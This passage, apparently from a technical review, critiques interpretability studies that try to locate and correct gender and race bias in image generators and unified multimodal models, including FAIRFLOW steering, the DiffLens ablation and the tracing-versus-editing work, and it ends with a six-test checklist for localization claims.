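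### Copying one layer at a time

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in the first stage of FAIRFLOW by changing the activations and looking at the pictures. They worked with FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and used activation patching as follows:

1. Write two prompts that name the same occupation and differ only in a gender or race word, such as "a male nurse" and "a female nurse".
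2. Generate a picture from each prompt with the same seed, and save every layer's output.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace one layer's output with the saved output from the second run. Replace only the image tokens, and only in the early part of generation, from pure noise ($t=1.0$) to $t=0.7$.
4. Compare the new picture with the one from the second prompt, then repeat for every other layer.

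The score for layer $l$ is

$$C(l)=1-\mathrm{LPIPS}\bigl(x_l^{(s\leftarrow t)},\,x^{(t)}\bigr)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the picture of the female nurse and $x_l^{(s\leftarrow t)}$ is the patched picture. LPIPS is a distance that uses a neural network to approximate how different two images look to people. A high score means that copying this one layer made the picture look much like the female nurse.

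Chen and colleagues averaged the scores over gender and race. In FLUX.1-dev, the averages peaked sharply at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3, the peaks were less distinct, and the team chose the six highest-scoring layers: 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. They call these layers "semantic binding hubs" and describe them as sparse. That description fits FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 layers, but the six layers chosen in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium are a quarter of its 24.

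The score measures how similar two pictures look overall, not whether the gender changed. Two pictures from the same seed already look alike without patching, and "female" can also change the hair, clothes and background. A layer that controls composition could therefore score well even if it has little effect on gender. Counting how often a classifier's gender label switches would be a more direct test. Averaging over gender and race also hides whether the two depend on different layers.

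A more basic limitation is that both prompts name the attribute. The patching finds layers that respond to an explicit request for a woman, but a stereotype arises when the prompt leaves gender open. DiffLens has the same limitation. Zaleska and colleagues' results in a U-Net suggest that the two cases overlap, but the overlap may differ in a transformer.

### What the layers might do

Chen and colleagues then examined attention in the chosen layers. To see how widely the image tokens attended to each other, they calculated the share $P(i)$ of attention that each of the $N$ image tokens received, and from it a "globality" score:

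$$G=\frac{-\sum_i P(i)\log P(i)}{\log N}$$

The score is 1 when attention is spread evenly over the picture and 0 when it all goes to one token. The measure for attention from image to text uses prompts with an explicit attribute word and multiplies the attention to that word by the length of its value vector. A high result means the layer could write a lot of information from the word into the picture.

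The team proposes that the layers work in three stages. Early layers (2 in FLUX.1-dev, 0 and 1 in Stable Diffusion 3) spread attention widely and set up the rough structure. Middle layers (18 in FLUX.1-dev, 3 in Stable Diffusion 3) attend most strongly to the attribute word and add the concept to the image. Late layers (54 in FLUX.1-dev, 19 onward in Stable Diffusion 3) spread attention widely again and distribute the result over the whole image.

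Layer 26 in FLUX.1-dev doesn't fit this account, since it had a high patching score but little attention activity. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the layers after it process the attribute through their feed-forward parts, which work on each token separately.

The evidence is strongest for the middle stage, because patching and attention both point to the same layers. But the length of a value vector doesn't show which direction it pushes the image, and a neutral prompt has no attribute word to read. The peak at layer 18 may also have an architectural cause. FLUX.1-dev has 19 layers with separate weights for text and image, so if its layers are numbered from zero, as Stable Diffusion 3's are, layer 18 is the last one before the two streams merge.

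### When the picture changes the text

In a diffusion transformer, the image can change the text vectors. A partly generated image of a man could therefore make the vector for "engineer" more masculine, which could make the image more masculine in turn. Chen and colleagues looked for this feedback in Stable Diffusion 3. They ran three prompts with the same seed: the occupation alone, the occupation with the stereotypical attribute, and the occupation with the opposite attribute. At each stage, they compared the text features from the neutral run with those from the other two.

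The neutral features quickly became more similar to the stereotypical ones and stayed that way. Chen and colleagues conclude that the emerging image shifted the text features towards the stereotype. If information flowed only from text to image, they would expect a neutral prompt not to align strongly with either side.

That expectation assumes that the text encoder is unbiased. If the encoder already places "nurse" closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse", the neutral features could be closer to the female version without any influence from the image. Text tokens also attend to each other in every layer, which could strengthen the association. In the first step of generation, the latent is pure noise and contains no person, so a gender skew that appears then must come from the text or from defaults in the network's weights.

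A second experiment gives better evidence that the feedback path exists. When the team steered only the image tokens away from the stereotype, the text features shifted in the same direction. The team hadn't edited the text tokens, so the change must have come from the image tokens. However, the experiment doesn't show how much this feedback adds to the skew when nobody steers the image tokens.

To measure that, a researcher could block text tokens from attending to image tokens and count the people in the resulting pictures. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* used a similar technique, called attention knockout, to study how FLUX.2 copies details from a reference picture. If blocking the path made the mix of people shown as engineers more balanced without ruining the images, feedback would be part of the cause. If the mix stayed the same, the text features would be changing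 with the picture but not affecting who appears in it.

### Steering at the chosen layers

The second stage of FAIRFLOW corrects the images. It learns a steering vector $c_l$ for each attribute and each chosen layer $l$. Training adjusts these vectors until the steered run for "a male nurse" resembles the run for "a female nurse", both in the chosen layers and in the network's output. A penalty keeps the vectors short so that they don't absorb changes in lighting or background. During the early part of generation, the program adds the vector to the image tokens $h_l$ and scales the result back to its original length:

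$$\hat h_l=h_l+\alpha c_l,\qquad \tilde h_l=\frac{\|h_l\|}{\|\hat h_l\|}\,\hat h_l$$

For gender, the strength $\alpha$ was 7 in FLUX.1-dev and 3 in Stable Diffusion 3. The operator sets the mix of people by choosing how often to apply each attribute's vector.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 100 occupations that they hadn't used to find the layers. The table gives the parity scores, where 1 means equal shares.

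| Method | Where it acts | FLUX.1 gender | FLUX.1 race | SD 3 gender | SD 3 race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| FAIRFLOW | Image tokens | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.597 | 0.656 |
| Fair Diffusion | Prompt | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.648 | 0.468 |
| Weak Guidance | Text vectors | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.300 | 0.174 |
| FairImagen | Text vectors | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.173 | 0.218 |
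| BiasNeuron | Model weights | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.128 | 0.160 |

A gender score of 0.084 means the less common gender made up, on average, about 4% of the people shown for each occupation, and 0.600 means 30%. With six images per occupation, even a generator that chose each person's gender at random with equal odds would average only 0.69, so FAIRFLOW removed most of the measurable gender skew in both models. Fair Diffusion scored slightly higher for gender in Stable Diffusion 3, but it lowered the image quality score from 0.749 to 0.484, while FAIRFLOW lowered it only to 0.739. FAIRFLOW also added only 0.056 seconds per image.

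Chen and colleagues argue that text-side methods miss bias that forms inside the image network. FairImagen's weak results support this, but Weak Guidance, which also edits the text vectors, reached 0.486 for gender in FLUX.1-dev. Editing the text vectors can therefore still influence who appears, at least in that model.

The results are weaker evidence about where the skew begins. As with DiffLens, the balance comes from the operator's choice of vectors, and any method that could reliably change a man into a woman in the image would score well. Steering randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3 also raised the gender score, to 0.430. The steering vector seems to matter at least as much as the layers where it is added. Using the plain difference between the two runs as the vector, without further training, gave a gender score of 0.090, slightly worse than with no correction.

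### The skew in unified models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, tested six unified multimodal models on 50 occupations, with 160 images for each. Their bias score is the average gap between the shares of any two groups, where $K$ is the number of groups:

$$\mathrm{bias}=\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{i<j}\bigl|\mathrm{freq}(i)-\mathrm{freq}(j)\bigr|$$

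For gender, the score is the gap between the shares of men and women. The six models scored between 0.83 and 0.90, while an unspecified version of Stable Diffusion scored 0.67. Janus-Pro scored highest, at 0.90, which corresponds to about 95% of people in a typical occupation being shown as one gender.

The scores for race, 0.42 to 0.48, are lower but no milder, because the highest possible score with four groups is 0.5. The limit is 0.5 because, even when everyone has the same label, the three absent groups have no gaps between them. A score of 0.48 means that nearly everyone in a typical set of images had the same racial label. Liu and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion's bias as moderate, but its race score of 0.42 is 84% of the maximum.

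These results don't establish that unifying the tasks makes a model more stereotyped. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger comparison with 52 occupations, again with 160 images each. Its gender classifier agreed with human labels on 98.9% of a balanced set of 720 images. The table shows gender disparity in both audits. Higher values mean more skew, but the two columns may not use exactly the same scale.

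| Model | Type | Liu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o | Unified | – | 0.98 |
| VILA-U | Unified | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Harmon | Unified | – | 0.90 |
| Janus-Pro | Unified | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Show-o | Unified | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BAGEL | Unified | – | 0.75 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Image generator | – | 0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Image generator | – | 0.59 |
| LlamaGen | Image generator | – | 0.58 |

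Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two types a "generation gap". It is large on average, but BAGEL is almost level with FLUX.1-dev. LlamaGen predicts image tokens, as VILA-U does, yet it had the lowest gender disparity of all, so token prediction alone can't explain the gap. The models also differ in their training data, which neither audit controlled for.

Commercial multimodal models vary too. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) used 75 neutral prompts and found that the share of men ranged from 46.7% to 73.3% depending on the model. Across all 13 models, men made up 93% of the people shown for professions stereotyped as male, 22.5% for those stereotyped as female and 68.3% for the rest. With about 74 images per model, the highest and lowest of 13 identical models would differ by roughly 15 percentage points by chance.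 The observed gap is 27 points, so some of it probably reflects real differences between the models. This fits Contreras's view that a high level of bias results from design choices and is not inevitable.

### Is the language model the source?

Liu and colleagues also tried to find where the skew arises in VILA-U. They divided the model into the image tokenizer (including its decoder) and the language model, which reads the prompt and predicts the image tokens.

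To test the tokenizer, Liu and colleagues ran a balanced set of FairFace photographs through its encoder and trained a linear probe to predict gender from the resulting vectors. The probe was highly accurate. Prompts that named a group, such as "Asian professor", also overwhelmingly produced pictures of that group. The researchers conclude that the tokenizer preserves these attributes and is unlikely to be the source of the stereotypes.

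The probe shows that information about gender survives encoding, but it doesn't measure whether the conversion shifts people from one group to another. A simple test would be to encode the balanced photographs, decode them and count the women and men in the results. If half the faces were still women, the tokenizer would not be adding its own skew.

For the language model, the team generated images from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a firefighter" and from versions that named a gender or race. They saved the image tokens before decoding and compared their distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

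$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P\|Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and largest when they have no tokens in common. The tokens for the neutral prompt were closest to those for whichever group dominated the finished images. For example, if most of the firefighters were men, the neutral tokens resembled those for "a male firefighter". Liu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the main source of the bias.

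But this result follows almost automatically from the skew in the images. If 95 of 100 neutral prompts produce pictures of men, and the decoder reproduces its tokens faithfully, most of the tokens generated from those prompts must be tokens for pictures of men. They will resemble the tokens for "a male firefighter" regardless of why the model drew men. If a hidden prompt rewriter had added "male" to 95 of the 100 prompts, the test would give the same result, wrongly pointing to the language model as the source.

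The test shows that the skew exists before the decoder turns the tokens into pixels. This makes the decoder an unlikely source but leaves nearly every other possibility open. In VILA-U, the language model handles every step from the prompt to the image tokens, including interpreting the word "firefighter", applying what it has learned about how firefighters look and randomly drawing each token. The equivalent conclusion for Stable Diffusion would be that the bias comes from the text encoder, the denoising network or the sampling settings. The abstract of the version of *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, is more cautious and says that the language model "appears to be a primary origin".

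The tokenizer and the language model are not fully independent. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* trained the same language models with different tokenizers and found that the choice of tokenizer can affect how well the model predicts text. So a tokenizer could influence what the language model learns even if it introduces no skew when converting pictures.

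Activation patching could separate the language model's processing of the prompt from its generation of the image. In a model that predicts one token after another, prompt tokens can't attend to the image tokens that follow, so the image can't change the prompt's activations as it can in a diffusion transformer. A researcher could copy the activations for "firefighter" from a run that names a woman into a neutral run, and then do the same for the activations at the image positions. If the first change were enough to produce women, the model's processing of the prompt would control gender. Repeating this for many occupations, starting from neutral prompts, would locate the source of the stereotypes more precisely within the language model.

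### Answering questions and drawing people

Liu and colleagues report a "partial alignment" in unified models, meaning a model can show little bias when interpreting images but a lot when generating them. To test interpretation, they asked each model for the gender of a person in an occupation, with "male", "female" and "unknown" as the options. They sampled 100 answers per question and calculated the same bias score as for the images.

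The finding is limited because the models received an empty image with each question. With nobody to interpret, the test measured whether they assigned a gender to an occupation by default, and most did. Janus was the clearest case of partial alignment, as it often did not choose a gender when answering but still drew heavily skewed images. A model can answer "unknown", but when it draws a firefighter's face, it usually has to give the person a recognisable gender. The gap between answers and images could therefore come from the options available in each task rather than from different associations with firefighters.

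Zhao and colleagues asked the models to name the occupation of the person in each of about 27,000 photographs and generated images. For single attributes such as gender, accuracy differed little between groups, with scores of 0.02 to 0.07 for the gap. This is better evidence that unified models can treat groups fairly evenly when they interpret images.

Even so, one association could produce both results. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a mechanic being a man, and is then given a picture whose details are 1,000 times as likely if the mechanic is a woman. The odds that the mechanic is a woman rise from 1 to 9 to about 111 to 1, so the model will almost certainly identify her correctly. A neutral prompt contains no such evidence, so the model will draw men 90% of the time. The association would therefore be visible only when the model generates images.

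Liu and colleagues also retrained VILA-U on balanced images from FLUX.1-dev. Training it to recognise people's gender and race in these images lowered the gender bias in its own output only from 0.89 to 0.83. Training it to generate the images from neutral prompts lowered the score to 0.27. The team suggests that bias in recognising images and bias in generating them may arise from different mechanisms. The experiment doesn't settle this, because a model can learn to recognise a female mechanic and still associate the job mainly with men.

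They also developed a method called balanced preference optimisation, which penalises the model for assigning a higher likelihood to one group's image than another's. It added little to ordinary training on balanced images. The gender score was 0.25 instead of 0.27, while the race score was slightly worse, at 0.26 instead of 0.23. Correcting gender also left race as skewed as before.

Text and images can differ in commercial systems as well. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park and colleagues gave their two-person scenarios to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as writing tasks. The stories followed the stereotype about as often as the photos from the two companies' image models did, but fewer stories were neutral, so more of them must have reversed the stereotype. Testing a company's text model is therefore a poor substitute for testing its images.

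### Tracing bias in newer unified models

Some unified models have more parts than VILA-U, so researchers can look for bias in more places. In BLIP3-o, a language model produces vectors that describe the intended picture, a projection layer converts them, and a diffusion network generates the image. Zhao and colleagues found little bias in the parts that interpret images and text. The vectors for the intended picture were nearly identical from run to run, with a consistency of about 0.97. The projection layer distorted the geometry of these vectors by a factor of about 1.4, which the team interprets as amplification of bias. Since the diffusion network was fairly balanced in most of their control tests, they place the main problem in the projection layer.

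In Harmon, by contrast, the projection layer seemed to reduce the bias, but the decoder, which fills in the picture over a series of steps, increased it rapidly during the first ten. Zhao and colleagues compare this growth to a snowball. If they are right, the language model isn't the main source of bias in either system, and Liu and colleagues' conclusion doesn't extend beyond models like VILA-U.

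The evidence is suggestive but indirect because these probes measure signals without changing them. Stable Diffusion's text encoder always gives the same vectors for the same prompt, so a consistency of 0.97 isn't a bias in itself. The diffusion network may compensate for the stretching in the projection layer or be unaffected by it. In Harmon, any person's gender becomes easier to read as the picture fills in, even if the generator draws equal numbers of men and women. Showing that the decoder adds to the skew would require comparing the final gender shares with those implied by the decoder's input.

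Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, changed the model itself. They studied Janus-Pro and BAGEL, starting from the idea that switching "male" to "female" should change the activations in the same way for every occupation. For an occupation $c$, the change in layer $l$ is

$$\Delta^{(l)}(c)=h^{(l)}(\text{male},c)-h^{(l)}(\text{female},c)$$

In Janus, the direction of this change differed from the average by about 30 degrees across the attributes and types of input they tested. For gender, occupations stereotyped as male and those stereotyped as female tended to deviate in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues treat the average as legitimate knowledge about gender and the deviations as bias. They then removed directions related to the occupations themselves and combined what was left for gender, race and age, and for text and images, into a few shared directions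 $\Phi$. Finally, they edited the weights $W$ so that the layers could no longer write along these directions:

$$W_{\text{new}}=(I-\Phi\Phi^{T})\,W$$

The edit removes only three directions per layer in Janus-Pro and four in BAGEL. The table shows the gender results before and after the edit.

| Task and measure | Janus-Pro | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| Generating images: parity score, higher is better | 0.25 → 0.37 | 0.23 → 0.31 |
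| Assigning social traits to people in images: skew, lower is better | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| Writing descriptions: difference between groups, lower is better | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.17 → 0.16 |

One edit reduced the skew in both generating and interpreting images, which suggests that the two tasks share part of the mechanism. This makes it less likely that the mechanisms are entirely separate, a possibility Liu and colleagues raised. The effect on written descriptions was too small to support much of a conclusion.

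Removing any small set of directions might also make a model's output less typical, so the same edit with random directions would be a useful comparison. In Janus-Pro, the edit made the text less fluent and the images match their prompts slightly less well, so general disruption could explain some of the change. In BAGEL, the written descriptions stayed as fluent and the images matched their prompts as well as before, but the text it wrote about images became slightly less fluent. Disruption is therefore a less likely explanation for BAGEL's results, though still possible.

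Even when Lin and colleagues used prompts that assigned the genders in equal numbers, Janus-Pro had a parity score of only 0.46 and BAGEL 0.72, perhaps because the models ignored some instructions or because DeepFace mislabelled some faces. If these scores are treated as ceilings, the edit closed more than half of the gap between the original score and the ceiling in Janus-Pro, but only about a sixth in BAGEL. The edit changed only the layers that text and images share, so some of BAGEL's remaining skew could come from the parts it uses only to generate images.

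## Testing a claim to have found the source

Chen and colleagues conclude that FAIRFLOW, which steers a few layers of a diffusion transformer, "neutralizes the bias formation process at its root". That is a much stronger claim than that the layers can change who appears in the images. Claims to have found the source of a stereotype often combine four statements about a component, such as a layer, and each statement needs its own evidence.

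| Statement about the component | Evidence that supports it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| It contains information about gender | A probe can read gender from its activations | Liu and colleagues' probe on VILA-U's image tokenizer |
| It affects the gender drawn | Changing its activations changes who appears | DiffLens, FAIRFLOW |
| It produces the skew under neutral prompts | Removing its gender signal shrinks the skew, without anyone choosing the new mix of people | Lin and colleagues' edit to Janus-Pro |
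| Training put the skew there | Retraining on different data, with everything else the same, changes the skew | OpenAI's two versions of GLIDE, for a whole model |

Suppose a researcher generates a male nurse and a female nurse from the same seed, then copies the last layer's output from the female run into the male run at every step. The male run will produce the image of the woman, because the network affects the picture only through its last layer. So the last layer contains information about gender and affects the gender shown, but this would be true wherever in the network the skew began.

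### How much the choice of layers matters

Chen and colleagues checked their choice of six layers in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium by also steering the bottom layers and a random selection of layers. The table gives the parity scores, where 1 means equal shares.

| Layers steered | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Bottom layers | 0.303 | 0.290 | 0.310 |
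| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Chosen layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

Randomly selected layers raised the gender score by 0.317, about two thirds of the 0.484 gain from the chosen layers. The proportion was slightly higher for race (69%) and for the combined groups (72%).

Chen and colleagues take the remaining third as confirmation that control over stereotypes lies mainly in the chosen layers. Each score covers 600 images, so the seeds alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 0.167. But the difference may also depend on which random layers were drawn, and the paper gives only one result for random layers. If the team drew six layers from all 24, there was an 86% chance of including at least one of the chosen ones.

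Steering strength mattered about as much as location. At a lower strength, the chosen layers reached only 0.467 for gender, and their race score of 0.396 was worse than the random layers' 0.506. Steering random layers damaged image quality slightly less, so those layers might have allowed stronger steering.

An experiment on a language model shows that a weak control can mislead. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a model with 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. They used probes to find the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction at these heads worked far better than doing the same at 16 random heads, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the heads the probes selected.

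Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the ones the probes had picked, and both came close to matching an edit of every head. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone was enough, and none of the five had a high probe score. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit, by itself, is little or no evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made.

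FAIRFLOW trains its steering vectors too, so its comparison is fairer than the simple one that Wang and Veitch started with. But Chen and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the steering strength for the random layers. A better control would draw 20 random sets of six layers, then train and tune the steering separately for each. If the chosen layers were no better than random ones, they would beat all 20 sets only about one time in 21.

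### Tracing a default instead of a request

Even with a perfect random control, FAIRFLOW's method of finding its layers would have a problem, because the activation patching used prompts that name the gender. An occupational stereotype is a difference between neutral prompts such as "a nurse" and "an engineer". Chen and colleagues used neutral prompts to follow the text features and to test the finished correction, but not to choose the layers.

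A researcher could trace the default more directly by swapping only the gender signal between two neutral runs. Let $d$ be the direction in a layer's activations that separates men from women, with length one, and let $h$ be the layer's activation averaged over the image. The researcher generates a nurse and an engineer from the same seed, then adds this correction to every image token in the nurse run:

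$$\bigl(d^{T}(h_{\text{engineer}}-h_{\text{nurse}})\bigr)\,d$$

If the layer carries the link between occupation and gender, the share of women among the nurses should move towards their share among the engineers, while the pictures should still show nurses. The size of the correction comes from the model's own defaults, so nobody chooses a target mix as in FAIRFLOW. Testing the layers in order, starting with the first layer of the first step, would show where the difference between the two jobs begins to have an effect.

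This test can also mislead. Wang and Veitch cite work showing that patching part of an activation can act through pathways that are normally dormant. The researcher should also give both runs the same amount of $d$ and check whether the gap between nurses and engineers closes. If the swap works but the gap doesn't close, the layer can change the default but probably isn't what normally produces it.

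### What the DiffLens ablation shows

*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* includes an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The test used P2, the face generator that takes no prompts and produces roughly seven women for every three men. The team edited different parts of the bottleneck, chosen either by how active they were or by attribution (their estimated effect on a classifier's gender label). The last column gives the CLIP similarity between the edited images and the originals.

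| What the team edited | Distance from equal shares | Similarity to original images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 | – |
| Most active neurons | 0.190 | 0.806 |
| Most active sparse features | 0.303 | 0.939 |
| Neurons chosen by attribution | 0.072 | 0.860 |
| Sparse features chosen by attribution | 0.002 | 0.948 |

Attribution accounts for most of the improvement in gender balance. Editing the most active neurons left the more common gender at about 63% of the faces, while editing neurons chosen by attribution brought it down to about 55%. Sparse features made the edits more precise, keeping the pictures much closer to the originals. But without attribution, editing the most active sparse features made the balance worse.

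The final distance of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because even a generator that assigned each gender by a fair coin toss would average about 0.006 over 10,000 images, the number used here. Another method, Latent Editing, reached 0.003 with a single learned direction and no sparse autoencoder, and its images were as similar to the originals as DiffLens's were. DiffLens did better than Latent Editing on age but worse on race.

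The team could also reverse P2's ratio to seven men for every three women by changing the strength of the edit. This shows that the edit can control gender, but, as with Stable Diffusion, it doesn't show where the skew came from. Attribution would find features that make a face look male or female even in a generator that drew equal numbers of men and women. A model without prompts also can't show how an occupation becomes associated with a gender.

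### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The ablation also has no random features as a control, and recent work suggests that this matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. The random versions scored nearly as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same for causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Common tests of sparse features can therefore give good results even when an autoencoder has learned little about the network.

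The DiffLens paper supports its claim that the features are distinct by reporting that their directions have a low average cosine similarity, 0.04. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are about as dissimilar, so the low similarity is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. A stronger test would give an autoencoder random directions, choose its features with the same attribution method and repeat the edits. If the faces were just as balanced and close to the originals, the results would be due to the attribution method rather than the learned directions.

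There is a separate dispute, mostly about language models, over whether sparse features are good for steering. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, noticed that many of the top-ranked features captured things like punctuation, and got better results by steering only the most relevant one. This method beat steering with a simple difference between average activations on mathematical reasoning and matched it on an instruction-following test. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also responds directly to *AxBench*, reporting that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

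The results may depend heavily on how researchers select features, as the results in DiffLens did. But even if sparse autoencoders clearly outperformed other methods, that would only show that they are good tools for changing a model's output.

### The best place to edit may be somewhere else

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where a model stores an association is also the best place to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model, could complete correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject of the sentence so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Separately, they edited individual layers to make the model give a false answer.

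Editing a fact was no more successful in the layers that restored it. At layer 6, the usual choice for the editing method used, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. They conclude that tracing shows where information travels rather than where an edit is effective, but they don't dismiss it as useless. By this reasoning, FAIRFLOW's success doesn't confirm that its tracing found the source, and a failure wouldn't have ruled that out. Hase and colleagues tested short factual sentences in two fairly small language models, so the results of tracing and editing could match more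 closely for stereotypes in images.

In one image generator, editing worked at the same layer that tracing had identified. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, added noise to words such as "Van Gogh" in prompts for Stable Diffusion, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Many layers in the U-Net could bring the style back, but only the first self-attention layer in the text encoder could. Editing that layer removed styles and objects in under a second, while the same edit in the encoder's other layers failed.

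However, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no such single point in the text encoders of two newer image generators, SDXL and DeepFloyd. They therefore tried a different test, giving a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. In SDXL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control style. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. The layers that controlled who appeared as the British monarch started at layer 6, while those for the US president started at layer 12. Edits at these DeepFloyd locations didn't work well. A layer that controls gender in images of nurses might likewise have little effect on gender in images of engineers.

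The two studies reach different conclusions about the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The 2023 study found style spread across the U-Net, with little role for cross-attention, while the 2024 study could change style through just two cross-attention layers. Both can be right because the 2023 study tested which layers could restore a style after noise had damaged the prompt, while the 2024 study tested which layers could remove it when given a different prompt.

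The prompt about the president is the closest of these cases to a stereotype, because it names an office but not the person who holds it. The 2023 edit made images for this prompt match Joe Biden better (a CLIP score of 0.29, up from 0.22) and Donald Trump worse (0.23, down from 0.28). But a fact has one correct answer, whereas a fair set of nurse images includes both men and women. An edit that mapped "nurse" to "male nurse" in the same way would replace images of only women with images of only men.

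### Six tests, in order

A researcher who thinks a component is the source of a gender stereotype should run these tests:

1. Change the component's activations and count who appears. A probe alone isn't enough.
2. Make the same change to random components of the same kind, with equal training and tuning, and report the range of results.
3. Use neutral prompts, both to find the component and to test it. Include jobs with opposite defaults, such as nurse and engineer. Removing the source of an occupational stereotype should narrow the gap between them, while removing a general default to men should raise the share of women in both.
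4. Test occupations that played no part in finding the component. Chen and colleagues did this well, using 30 occupations to find the layers and train the vectors, and 100 others for the main test. They also tried 50 more complex scenes. DiffLens tested only four occupations in Stable Diffusion, and two of them, nurse and receptionist, came from the same source as those used to train its autoencoder.
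5. Label the images with a second classifier. FAIRFLOW's scores depend entirely on DeepFace, which mistook many women for men in Doh and colleagues' tests. The score could therefore rise if steering only made the women's faces more conventionally feminine. For P2, the DiffLens team used FairFace both to label the images that trained its gender classifier and to score the results, so an error in FairFace could affect both.
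6. Check for unrelated changes by comparing each image with the unedited one from the same seed, including the clothes, pose, age and background. Chen and colleagues tested 200 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. With gender steering, Stable Diffusion 3 kept 99.8% of its original score for image quality and match to the prompt. But this score could miss a new pose or setting that fits the caption equally well. DiffLens's comparison with the original images is stricter, although a successful change of gender also lowers the similarity.

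A component that passed all six tests would be a strong candidate for producing the default, but researchers would learn little from its location about how training created it. Basu and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, had control layers similar to those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They suggest that these locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. But OpenJourney also inherited most of what Stable Diffusion had learned, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, a researcher would have to train the same network from scratch twice, once on balanced images and once on skewed ones, then run the neutral-prompt swap on both versions.
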